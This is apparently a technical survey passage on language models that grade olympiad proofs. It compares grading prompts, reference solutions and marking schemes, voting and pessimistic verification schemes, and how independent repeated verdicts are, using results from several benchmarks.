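GIMO helped very little on Challenge-19, where half the solutions have the wrong answer. It should have helped there if it made a grader better at checking mathematics. Qwen3-30B's precision was 60.4% with OPC and 64.9% with GIMO, and the GIMO figure varied by about six points from run to run. The model's recall fell from 67% with OPC to 16% with GIMO.

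Out of 100 solutions with right answers and 100 with wrong ones, Qwen3-30B accepted about 67 of the right and 44 of the wrong with OPC, and about 16 of the right and 8 of the wrong with GIMO. Being stricter should have raised precision more than this. Under the bell-curve model, a grader that separated right from wrong answers as well as Qwen3-30B did with OPC, but raised its cut-off until it accepted only 16% of the right ones, would have a precision of about 74%. For GLM-4.5-Air, the same calculation gives 83%, but the measured precision was 70%. GPT-OSS-120B accepted only 2% of the right answers with GIMO, too few to draw a conclusion.

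So GIMO's extra rejections depended on something only loosely related to whether the solution reached the right answer. Thoroughness of presentation is an obvious candidate, because a solver can reach the correct number with a sketchy argument or miss it through a slip in a long, careful one. Real gaps in some of the solutions with right answers may explain part of the lost recall, but they don't explain why wrong answers were accepted under GIMO. With only 19 problems, the comparison is suggestive at best.

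### Rewording a standard and changing it

Mahdavi and colleagues also ran two variants of GIMO. They don't print the wording, but the names and results suggest light edits to the same instructions.

For Qwen3-30B on VerProofArena, the three versions of GIMO had a precision of 55% to 58% and a recall of 87% to 89%. Those differences are about the size of the variation between runs. The differences on VerProofBench were also small for both Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-120B. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B on VerProofArena, where recall was 45% with the original prompt and 54% and 55% with the two variants. At most about 34 proofs in that set are valid, so a difference of ten points in recall amounts to three or four proofs. By comparison, switching from GIMO to OPC raised GPT-OSS-120B's recall by 54 points.

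Five other prompts, identified only by number, gave results close to those of General Summary and OPC. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5% to 7% of the invalid proofs in VerProofBench with each of the five. Qwen3-30B varied more, accepting about 54% with one and 32% with another, though its recall differed by only four points between the two. Without the wording, we can't tell whether those two prompts set different standards or expressed the same one differently. Either way, results from a strong grader don't reliably show how much wording will matter for a weak one.

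Qu and colleagues test the effect of changing the standard more cleanly. They needed a grader to reward a small proof-writing model during training, so they tried five prompts, each with a marking scheme, on GPT-OSS-20B, using 438 human-marked solutions to 22 problems. For each problem, they subtracted the grader's average score from each of its scores, did the same for the human scores, and measured how far apart the results were.

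This measure ignores a constant difference in strictness between the grader and human markers. Suppose the markers give three solutions to a problem 0, 3 and 6 points. A grader that gives them 1, 4 and 7 is one point too generous each time, and its error is zero. A grader that gives all three solutions 3 points has the right average, but its error is 2.

The average errors of the five prompts still ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 points. Two of the prompts share almost all their text, but one calls the marking scheme "advisory guidance, not a script", while the other requires the grader to follow it and take points off for a missing step. This difference changed what the grader was supposed to reward, and it lowered the average error from 1.43 points with the lenient prompt to 1.21 with the strict one, the lowest of the five.

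GIMO came second, with 1.36, and OPC came last, with 1.57. GIMO's ranking is surprising given the harm it did to GPT-OSS-120B's grading, but that harm may have been mostly excess strictness, which this measure largely removes. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two tests differ in several other ways, including the size of the model.

The prompt seems to matter less when the standard is fixed. Ospanov and colleagues tried three grading templates on Trojan-Bench, always with the reference solution and the marking scheme, and took the most common of 16 grades. Between templates, agreement with the experts differed by no more than 0.02 in kappa for Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and by 0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. The gap between the best and worst of the four models was larger, from 0.29 to 0.39 depending on the template. With 48 solutions, the differences of 0.11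 may be partly due to chance.

Much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity is therefore disagreement about what counts as a proof. A prompt that sets a 5-point pass mark and one that asks for complete rigour should produce different verdicts if the grader follows its instructions. True prompt sensitivity is a change in verdicts when the wording changes but the standard stays the same. This effect looks small for strong graders and is hard to measure for weak ones.

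### Newer graders

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with more recent models. It tests GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at low and high reasoning effort, and four open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The proofs come from three sets of olympiad-level problems. Besides GIMO, the study uses a short prompt that asks only whether the solution is logically sound and reaches the correct answer, and a third prompt based on the 7-point scale.

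GIMO caused the largest drop in balanced accuracy, and GPT-5.2 at high effort lost the most, 27.3%. If the loss is in percentage points, the sum of recall and the true negative rate must have fallen by almost 55 points. GIMO brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, so the loss came from rejecting valid proofs.

This result also tests whether GIMO merely applies a higher standard. In two of the three sets, Naik and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it had earned all 7 points. GIMO should fit those labels better than it fits VerProofBench's cut-off of 6, yet it still produced the most false rejections. It may demand more rigour than full marks require, since olympiad markers don't insist on a justification for every routine step. Alternatively, as the team suggests, checking one step at a time may lead a grader to object to something that a later part of the proof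 resolves. An expert could read the grader's objections to proofs that had earned full marks to tell whether it was obeying an unreasonable instruction or making a mistake.

The team also measured self-consistency by running each grader three times on each proof with the same prompt and counting how often all three verdicts matched. This measure is demanding, since a grader that accepts a given proof 90% of the time gives three matching verdicts only 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). The open-weight models came within about 10% of the best models in balanced accuracy but were up to 25% less consistent. Unless researchers run each prompt several times, they can mistake that inconsistency for an effect of wording.

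### Two ways to miss an error

The open-weight models rejected valid proofs about as often as the leading models did, but they accepted flawed proofs more often. Naik and colleagues, who call these errors "false negatives", therefore read the models' explanations for them and found two common failures.

In the first, the grader repeats the flawed step and approves it. The team's example is a proof that combines inequalities in an invalid way. The GIMO prompt contains a simple case of this, in which a proof concludes from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D* that *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*. If *A* = 5, *B* = 4, *C* = 3 and *D* = 0, this would give 2 > 4. A grader that restates the inference in its own words without trying any numbers is likely to accept it, as the proof writer did.

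In the second failure, the grader notices a gap in the proof, works out the missing argument itself and then accepts the proof as if the writer had supplied it. For example, the solution that adds up the first 100 odd numbers checks only three cases, but a capable grader knows why the pattern continues and can easily fill in the reason. It has then confirmed that the claim is true, not that the solution proves it. Greater mathematical ability doesn't prevent this, because it lets the grader fill more gaps.

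GIMO deals with the second failure by forbidding repairs. A prompt the team calls Proof Repair instead tells the grader to act as an editor and try to fix the proof, asking of each step what would have to change if it were wrong. If the proof needs specific changes, the verdict is "incorrect". The grader still fills the gap, but it has to write down what it added, and the addition counts against the proof. In the team's example, the short prompt led GPT-OSS-120B to invent a missing justification, while Proof Repair led it to report that the proof had left out some cases.

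The team describes the rule as rejecting proofs that need non-trivial fixes, but the printed prompt tells the grader to accept a proof only if it "needs no repairs". Almost any proof can be improved, so a grader that applies this wording literally could reject the √2 proof for one missing sentence.

### Searching for better prompts automatically

Proof Repair came out of an automated search. Naik and colleagues took 140 invalid and 60 valid proofs, then gave GPT-5 Mini a correct proof and the marking scheme and had it describe the error in each invalid one. They checked 15 of these descriptions by hand. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then wrote and revised prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, aiming for a set in which, for every invalid proof, at least one prompt exposed the right error.

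The search produced 12 prompts that together caught all but three of the 140 errors, though no single prompt came close to that total. The strictest, Extreme Skeptic, defaults to a verdict of "incorrect" and caught 108. Others target particular kinds of error, such as conclusions that don't follow or lemmas with simple counterexamples. Two of the prompts gave opposite verdicts on 51% of the problems.

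The team concludes that even small models have the mathematical ability to find these errors and mainly need to be asked the right questions. The evidence for GPT-OSS-120B is fairly good, since a detection counted only if it matched the description of the error. But the search tuned the prompts on these same proofs. Although the team asked for general prompts, the one that checks lemmas warns about removing an edge from a star-shaped graph, which looks like a leftover from a particular proof. With the same prompts, Qwen3.5-35B detected 90 of the 140 errors, and about 85% of those detections matched the descriptions, so it found roughly 76 errors, or just over half, for the right reason.

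Catching an error with at least one of 12 prompts is also much easier than grading, since a grader must accept valid proofs as well. If each prompt independently rejected 10% of valid proofs, 72% of valid proofs would get at least one rejection. Individual prompts actually rejected up to 37%. The team therefore ran a second search for prompts whose votes could be combined.

In that second stage, when the team merged all the instructions into one long prompt and ran it once, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as with an ordinary prompt. Adding more items to a checklist doesn't ensure that the grader will check each one properly.

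### Separating wording from chance

Two studies of language models as judges of other kinds of text show how to measure the effect of wording properly. Neither includes proofs.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each item came with two wordings of the same question, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate", and every judge received each version twice. If a judge gives the same answer 96% of the time when the wording stays the same and 90% when it changes, the rewording lowers agreement by six percentage points. Without the repeats, it would seem to lower agreement by ten.

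Rewording reduced agreement on all four of the study's tasks. The loss was largest, about three times the next largest, when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, while the other tasks asked them to choose between two options. If the pattern carries over to proofs, a score from 0 to 7 will depend on wording more than a verdict of correct or incorrect does. The scale may not fully explain the difference, because coherence remained the least stable task when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories. Coherence is also vaguer than factual accuracy, and "sufficiently rigorous" may be similarly vague.

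A common way to make a judge more repeatable is to lower its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* that this can make the prompt's wording matter more. They asked Qwen3.6-27B to compare pairs of answers using 48 versions of the prompt. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeated calls almost vanished, but their estimate of how much the verdicts depended on the prompt rose nearly fivefold. Gemma 4 31B changed in the same direction.

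Suppose a grader accepts a proof 60% of the time with one prompt and 40% of the time with another. At temperature 0 it always gives the more likely verdict, so it accepts the proof every time with the first prompt and never with the second. Repeated runs with the same prompt then agree perfectly, but the verdict depends entirely on which prompt is used.

Taking a majority vote has a milder form of this effect. With five votes, acceptance rates of 60% and 40% become 68% and 32%, so a 20-point gap between prompts grows to 37 points. Mahdavi and colleagues report majorities of five, so their results may overstate how much a single verdict depends on the prompt.

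### A procedure for choosing a prompt

1. Decide on the standard before writing any prompt. State the lowest passing score, the slips that are tolerable and the routine steps that a proof may skip. Use the same cut-off for the labels, or the test will count differences of standard as mistakes.
2. Write several prompts that all state this standard but direct the search for errors differently. One might simply ask for a verdict, another might forbid repairs and a third might require them. Include a plain rewording of one prompt as a control, to show how much the results change when only the words do.
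3. Test the prompts on labelled proofs of problems that played no part in writing them. An automated search needs this separation most, because it can fit a prompt to a few particular proofs.
4. Use the model, temperature and number of votes planned for real use, and run each prompt several times. A difference between two prompts means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same one.
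5. Report the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate for every prompt, including those that did badly. Readers can then work out precision for their own base rate. Qwen3-30B's rates on VerProofBench imply a precision of 70% with OPC and 92% with GIMO when half the proofs are valid, but only 11% and 37% when 5% are.
6. Choose according to which mistake costs more, and repeat the test whenever the grader changes. The prompt that made Qwen3-30B usefully strict made GPT-OSS-120B reject most of the valid proofs it saw.

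## Giving the grader a reference solution or marking scheme

A reference solution or marking scheme gives the grader information about the particular problem, which the prompt's general standard of proof does not. Either one usually brings the grader's scores closer to those of human markers, and the marking scheme has the larger effect. Their effect is less consistent when the grader only judges whether a proof is correct.

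### What each kind of context supplies

A reference solution gives the grader one way to solve the problem and the final answer, if there is one, so the grader no longer has to solve the problem itself. A marking scheme shows how much credit an unfinished proof deserves.

A reference solution or marking scheme can lead a grader to compare texts instead of checking the argument. Suppose the reference solution for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers writes each number as a difference of squares. The marking scheme gives 3 points for that identity, 3 for cancelling the terms and 1 for the answer. Another solver pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 200. This proof is valid, but a grader that followed the scheme literally would give it 1 point. A grader might also make the opposite mistake and give high marks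 to a proof that copies the reference almost line by line but contains one false step.

### Scoring proofs from 0 to 7

ProofBench, a dataset by Ma and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison of reference solutions and marking schemes as context for a grader. It has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one solution per problem, 435 in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable. Five experts then scored the proofs, using the schemes as a guide and giving credit for valid alternative routes. When two or more experts scored the same proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

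The team ran six graders with four kinds of context. The table gives the average error, the average distance in points from the experts' score. Bias is the average of the grader's score minus the experts', so a positive bias means the grader was too generous.

| Grader | Error, no context | Error, reference | Error, scheme | Error, both | Bias, scheme | Bias, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
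| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Giving graders only a marking scheme cut their error by a third to a half, while giving them only a reference solution cut it by 4% to 21%. The scheme also helped every grader rank the three proofs of each problem correctly, so it did more than make them stricter.

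Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme reduced the error only for o3. The bias columns show that the reference made all six graders more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This probably helped o3 because it was too harsh by about 0.4 points with the scheme alone, while most of the others were already too generous. The ordering of proofs improved for three graders and got worse for three, so the reference seems to have changed how strictly they graded more than how well they distinguished better proofs from worse ones.

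Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 gave too much credit to weak proofs. It scored proofs worth 0 to 2 points about 1.7 points higher than it did with both, but scored proofs worth 5 to 7 points about 0.8 points lower. Without a marking scheme, the grader had little basis for judging how far an unfinished argument had got.

Some of the scheme's benefit comes from matching the human markers' conventions. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme, written by the same model or by another one, its scores moved further from the experts'. One reasonable scheme might give 3 points for a lemma and another 1 point. A grader using the wrong scheme would then be two points off on a proof that got no further than the lemma, even if it assessed the mathematics correctly.

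The team also varied how literally the grader had to follow the scheme. Telling it to penalise any deviation lowered the average error for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were too generous, and raised it for o3. But all three models ranked the proofs less accurately. These results would be expected if a literal reading lowers scores overall and also penalises some valid alternative approaches.

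### ProofGrader and choosing among sixteen proofs

The team's best grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 both kinds of context, allows it to credit other routes, and takes the median score of five runs. Using the median reduced the average error from 0.98 for single runs to 0.93. That gain is small next to the 0.7 points that o3 gained from context, but repeated runs also make the score more stable.

To test how well ProofGrader selects proofs, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025. Human experts gave the proofs that ProofGrader picked an average of 4.14 points. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62, and picking with a simple grader that only judged proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. ProofGrader therefore closed 78% of the gap between the simple grader and perfect selection.

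Context explains only part of the improvement, because the 0-to-7 scale also helps. A grader that simply accepts five of the 16 proofs cannot choose among them, whereas scores usually distinguish them. The scale is also useful when every proof is flawed, and only 14 of the 29 problems had a proof worth 6 points or more. Even on this scale, o3 picked significantly worse proofs without context. But when Mahdavi and colleagues tried GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B as selectors, averaging 32 judgements per proof, neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme helped, and Qwen3-235B did worse with both. With 29 problems, one different choice changes the success rate by more than three percentage points, so the disagreement may be partly due to chance.

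The team examined ProofGrader's remaining mistakes by reading 50 solutions on which at least two of its five runs differed from the experts' scores by two or more points. Some overscored proofs matched the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated techniques, but their central claims were false. Underscored proofs often had an early slip that didn't matter, or a single flaw that the grader had counted twice.

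### Agreement on averages and on single proofs

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, report two results from Google DeepMind that seem to conflict. In the first, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. This grader, ProofAutoGrader, marked 840 solutions by 14 models to the 60 problems in the IMO-ProofBench benchmark. Its average score for each model correlated with the human average at 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Across 170 internal systems tested on the advanced problems, the correlation was 0.87.

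The second result comes from IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to the advanced problems. The grader sees only the problem and the solution, and labels the solution correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four labels are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best grader, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model inside ProofAutoGrader, was right 44.3% of the time.

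The tests differ in averaging as well as context. If a grader's errors on single proofs are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in its average over 30 proofs has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points (2/√30). Human graders gave the models averages from 3% to 66% of the available points on the advanced problems, so even an unreliable grader could rank most of the models correctly. Being equally generous to every model also wouldn't lower the correlation. Luong and colleagues mention both context and averaging but don't measure their effects separately, so the correlation of 0.93 doesn't show how much the context helped.

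ProofAutoGrader does less well on single proofs. It sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was sometimes too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions, even though its prompt describes the reference as "one valid approach". Ospanov and colleagues used the same prompt with the newer Gemini 3 Pro on the 48 solutions in Trojan-Bench, taking the most common of 16 grades for each solution. Agreement with the human grades reached a kappa of 0.44, compared with 0.76 between the human annotators. The prompt's general scale defines only the scores 0, 1, 6 and 7, which probably made grading harder because these solutions could earn any score.

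### Judging proofs correct or incorrect

Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that adding a marking scheme or a reference solution gave no significant gain, but their figures for untrained graders are more mixed. The table compares results with and without a marking scheme, using the OPC prompt and a majority of five verdicts. "Arena" and "Bench" stand for VerProofArena and VerProofBench.

| Grader and test set | Precision without | Precision with | Recall without | Recall with | F1 without | F1 with |
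|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Arena | 22.9 | 24.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 37.2 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, Bench | 39.2 | 60.8 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 54.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Arena | 46.3 | 44.3 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 63.1 | 61.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Bench | 73.6 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 79.9 | 76.0 | 79.9 |

On VerProofBench, the marking scheme raised Qwen3-30B's F1 by 16 points, about ten times the variation between runs. The share of invalid proofs the grader accepted fell from about 40% to 15%. Unlike the change from OPC to the stricter GIMO prompt, the marking scheme mostly helped the grader tell valid proofs from invalid ones. Under the bell-curve model, the separation between valid and invalid proofs rose from 1.6 standard deviations to 2.0. For GPT-OSS-120B, it rose from 2.2 to 2.4.

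The marking scheme barely helped on VerProofArena. For every valid proof that Qwen3-30B accepted there, it accepted 3.4 invalid ones without the scheme and 3.1 with it. The model can reject invalid proofs in this set, since the GIMO prompt had already raised its precision there to 57.6%. Perhaps the scheme helped so little because many of the invalid proofs include its steps but don't justify them properly, a fault that the GIMO prompt targets directly. Mahdavi and colleagues don't test this explanation.

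Giving a correct reference solution to GPT-5, a much stronger grader, also did not stop it from accepting invalid attempts at the two hard USAMO problems.

### The jump on problems with known answers

The largest gain in the study is on Challenge-19, where the rubric raised Qwen3-30B's precision from 60.4% to 92.3%. But the rubric there is just the expected final answer, so the grader only had to compare two whole numbers.

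Qwen3-30B now accepted about 77 of every 100 solutions with right answers, up from 67, and six or seven of every 100 with wrong answers, down from 44. A program that compared the numbers would accept all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. So 92.3% precision is slightly disappointing for answer-matching, and it is very little evidence of how well the model checks proofs.

GPT-OSS-120B's precision rose from 86.2% to 99.6%, but its recall stayed at about 50%, meaning it still rejected about half of the solutions whose answers it could see were right. It must have been objecting to something in the arguments, but the test can't show whether those objections were sound.

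### Flawed copies of the reference

Trojan-Bench is a harder test of whether a grader checks a proof or just compares it with the reference solution, because its flawed solutions began as correct reference solutions. Ospanov and colleagues gave graders both the reference solution and the marking scheme, or neither. The table uses the most common of 16 grades. Both DeepSeek models ran with reasoning switched on.

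| Grader | Kappa without | Kappa with | Bias without | Bias with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.65 | −1.08 | +0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.42 | 0.63 | −1.35 | −0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.64 | −0.06 | +0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.62 | −0.56 | +0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.33 | 0.45 | +1.58 | +1.38 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.25 | +1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.31 | +1.81 |
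| Kimi K2.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | −1.00 | +2.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.06 | +1.27 | +3.04 |

Context raised kappa by only 0.06 on average, because losses for some graders partly offset large gains for others. It also made every grader in the table except Gemini 3 Pro more generous. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that weaker graders treat the scheme as a checklist and award most of the points on each line. A near-copy of the reference contains something that looks right for every line.

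Part of the fall in kappa comes from this generosity rather than from a reduced ability to tell better solutions from worse ones. With the context, GPT-5 Mini's grades correlated slightly better with the experts' (0.57, up from 0.51), even though its kappa fell. For Kimi K2.5, the correlation fell by 0.05 and kappa by 0.14. Differences this small are uncertain with 48 solutions to six problems, unlike a rise of two or three points in the average grade.

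### Deriving a scheme from the closest solution

A grader is less likely to penalise an unusual route if its reference takes the same one. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, built a grader on this idea using Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Hamed Mahdavi led this work. The Mahdavi of the NVIDIA study is Sadegh Mahdavi.) They collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum, then split the grading into five steps:

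1. Sort the reference solutions into groups that use similar methods.
2. Find the group closest to the proof being graded.
3. Break that reference into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
4. Divide 7 points among the main ideas and write rules for partial credit.
5. Look for errors in the proof, both directly and by finding contradictions with the reference, then apply the scheme.

For the sum of odd numbers, the grader would compare a proof by pairing with a reference solution that also uses pairing, and would use a marking scheme that gives points for forming the pairs. The team also tried other ways of dividing the points. One gives more points to ideas that are hard to think of, and another gives points for reaching the same intermediate results as the reference solution. Much of the work depends only on the reference solutions, so the system can store the results and reuse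 them for later proofs.

The test sets were 90 solutions to IMO Shortlist problems and 385 solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO, thinned to reduce the number of zero grades. *RefGrader* reports that its multi-step method with a reference agreed better with human grades than a single call without one, on both sets and every measure. The two methods differ in the number of steps as well as the context. Extra steps don't always help. When Ma and colleagues had graders list a proof's errors before scoring it, with the same context, o4-mini's average grading error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 but o3's rose from 0.96 to 1.07.

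The method still depends on having a reference that uses the same approach as the proof being graded. If nobody has posted one, the closest group may be a poor match. Step 5 also treats a contradiction with the reference as an error in the proof. That is reasonable when two mathematical claims conflict, but a grader could mistake a different definition or construction for a conflict.

### Why the studies disagree

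The scoring scale explains part of the difference. In the RefGrader tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro without a reference gave too many points mainly to proofs worth 0 to 4, and graded those worth 5 or more much more accurately. If a reference solution or marking scheme lowers its score for a 1-point proof from 3 to 1, a two-point error disappears, but with a pass mark of 6 the verdict is "incorrect" either way. Studies that score partial credit can therefore show benefits that don't appear in studies of verdicts.

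The effect of this context also depends on where the flawed proofs come from. On ProofBench, where models wrote the proofs, GPT-4o's average error fell from 3.0 to 2.2 points when it was given both kinds of context. On Trojan-Bench, it rose from 2.1 to 3.1. The prompts and problems differ too, but the reversal is what one would expect from a grader that rewards resemblance to the reference. Such a grader would mark down a model's own failed attempt, which often looks unlike the reference, but pass a doctored copy of the reference.

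Weak graders may gain the most from a reference solution or marking scheme on ordinary proofs, but they are also the easiest to fool with a proof that resembles the reference. On ProofBench, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o gained more from a scheme than o3 did, because they had overscored so badly without one. On Trojan-Bench, several weaker graders did worse with the added context, while GPT-5 and the DeepSeek models did better.

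For contest problems, a marking scheme is a sensible default, preferably the one the human markers used. Before relying on a grader that uses one, a researcher should test it on valid proofs that take a different route and on copies of the reference solution with one fatal error, since ordinary test sets may lack both. A new theorem may have no reference solution, and Ospanov and colleagues describe writing a good marking scheme without one as an open problem.

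## Combining verdicts and choosing among candidate proofs

A grader may give different verdicts on the same proof, so researchers often run it several times and combine the results. They also use graders to choose the best of many proofs of one problem. Neither method needs training, but both work well only if the grader's mistakes are at least partly random.

### Majority votes and averages

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes a grader's usual verdict on a proof more likely, even when that verdict is wrong. If a grader accepts a flawed proof 80% of the time, a majority of five independent runs will accept it 94% of the time.

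The measured gains from majority voting are small. On the test proofs of the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues found that replacing one verdict with a majority of five raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.8% for GPT-5, from 85.4% to 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 83.8% to 85.3% for o4-mini. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.8%. Mahdavi and colleagues found that GPT-5 still accepted invalid attempts at the two hard USAMO problems when they took the majority of five verdicts.

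Averaging a grader's verdicts keeps information that a majority vote discards. If a grader accepts one proof in 17 of 32 runs and another in 31, a majority vote accepts both, but the second is the safer choice. When Mahdavi and colleagues used average verdicts to choose among eight proofs, the choices improved with more judgements per proof, up to about 32, and then levelled off.

Averages are less suited to grading a single proof. If half the runs give 0 points and half give 7, the average is 3.5, a grade that no run gave. On Trojan-Bench, Ospanov and colleagues found that the most common of 16 grades agreed with the experts about 2% better than the rounded average and about 5% better than a single grade. They ran the models at a low temperature, so the repeated grades differed little.

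A vote also ignores the reasons behind the verdicts. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that at least one of a grader's judgements often identified the real mistake in a proof, even when the others missed it. They had the same model read several of its judgements of a proof and pick the best one. On VerProofArena, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's precision from 46.3% to 54.5% and lowered its recall from 99.2% to 91.2%, which implies about a third fewer false acceptances. Qwen3-30B improved by a similar amount, and its precision on Challenge-19 rose from 60.4% to 66.3%. Without the matching recall figure, that last rise could simply mean that the grader became stricter.

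### Checking a proof step by step

Mahdavi and colleagues also used one prompt to have GPT-OSS-120B divide a proof into steps and another to check each step in turn, with that step highlighted. The proof passed only if every step was judged correct. On VerProofBench, precision rose from 73.6% to 89.4%, but recall fell from 78.5% to 36.4% and accuracy from 89.1% to 85.1%.

Under the all-steps rule, if a grader wrongly objects to 10% of sound steps, a valid ten-step proof passes only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

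Checking each step made GPT-OSS-120B much stricter but no better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. It accepted about 1% of the invalid proofs this way, compared with 8% when it graded whole proofs. Under the bell-curve model, the separation between valid and invalid proofs was about 1.9 standard deviations, slightly less than the 2.2 for whole-proof grading.

### Rejecting on one reported error

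Pessimistic verification applies a similar rule to repeated readings and fails a proof if the grader reports an error in any of them. The rationale is that a grader may detect a subtle error only occasionally, and a majority vote would then usually pass the flawed proof.

Suppose a grader detects the error in an invalid proof 30% of the time and wrongly reports an error in a valid proof 5% of the time. If its readings are independent, the rules compare as follows.

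| Rule | Invalid proof rejected | Valid proof rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 30% | 5% |
| Majority of five | 16% | 0.1% |
| Any one of five | 83% | 23% |

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* tests three versions of the rule. The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof. The vertical version cuts the proof into chunks of a few lines and has the grader concentrate on each chunk once. Progressive verification combines the two:

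1. The grader checks the whole proof.
2. If it finds no error, it checks each half separately.
3. If it still finds no error, it checks each quarter, and so on.
4. The process stops with a rejection after any round that finds an error. Otherwise it ends after a fixed number of rounds, and a minimum chunk size keeps the pieces from becoming too short.

With three rounds, a proof that survives needs up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. A proof with an obvious error may need only one, so most of the checks go to proofs that look sound.

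On the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench, three rounds of progressive verification raised GPT-5 Mini's true negative rate from about 66% to 82% and lowered its recall from 92% to 85%. The separation under the bell-curve model rose only from about 1.8 to 1.9 standard deviations, so the grader mostly just became stricter. Recall fell much less than with step-by-step grading. One likely reason is that the grader made at most seven checks, on chunks of several lines, so a valid proof had fewer chances to be wrongly rejected.

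Some of the lost recall may also come from faulty labels. The researchers reviewed proofs that the benchmark labelled correct but progressive verification rejected, and sorted the grader's objections into critical errors that the markers had missed, minor faults and nonsense.

| Grader | Proofs reviewed | Critical error | Minor fault | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
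| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The same rule therefore finds real errors when the grader is strong but mostly adds false alarms when it is weak. However, the review is biased in the method's favour, because it covered only proofs where correcting the label would help the grader, and because the people who judged the objections had designed the method.

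The team also used the method in a loop where Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote, checked and revised its own proofs. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, the model scored 13 points out of 42 with no checking, 17 with 12 simple checks per round and 22 with progressive verification. The progressive version used about a quarter fewer tokens than the simple one, but nearly eight times as many as a direct attempt. Most of its gain came from two problems, and the score on a third fell from 6 to 4. Each problem had only one scored attempt, so the ranking of the two methods could easily be due to chance.

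### Why repeated verdicts are not independent

The assumption in the calculation above, that each reading gives the grader a fresh chance to find the error, can be badly wrong, as results from Kong and colleagues show. They trained a grader from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, had it read each proof eight times and accepted the proof only if all eight verdicts were "correct". They tested it on 94 VerifierBench proofs held out from its training.

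| | One pass | Eight passes, measured | Eight passes, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |
| True negative rate | 77.0% | 85.0% | Over 99.99% |

Recall barely changed when a proof had to survive all eight passes, and 15% of the invalid proofs still survived. If the passes had been independent, a valid proof would have survived all eight only 19% of the time (0.814⁸), and almost no invalid proof would have survived.

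A simple pattern would produce these figures. Suppose the grader always accepts 79% of the valid proofs and nearly always rejects the rest. Suppose it also always accepts 15% of the invalid proofs and accepts each of the others on about 9% of passes. One pass then accepts 23% of the invalid proofs (15% plus 9% of the remaining 85%). Eight passes remove nearly all the occasional acceptances and leave the 15% that the grader always accepts, so further passes would catch almost no more invalid proofs.

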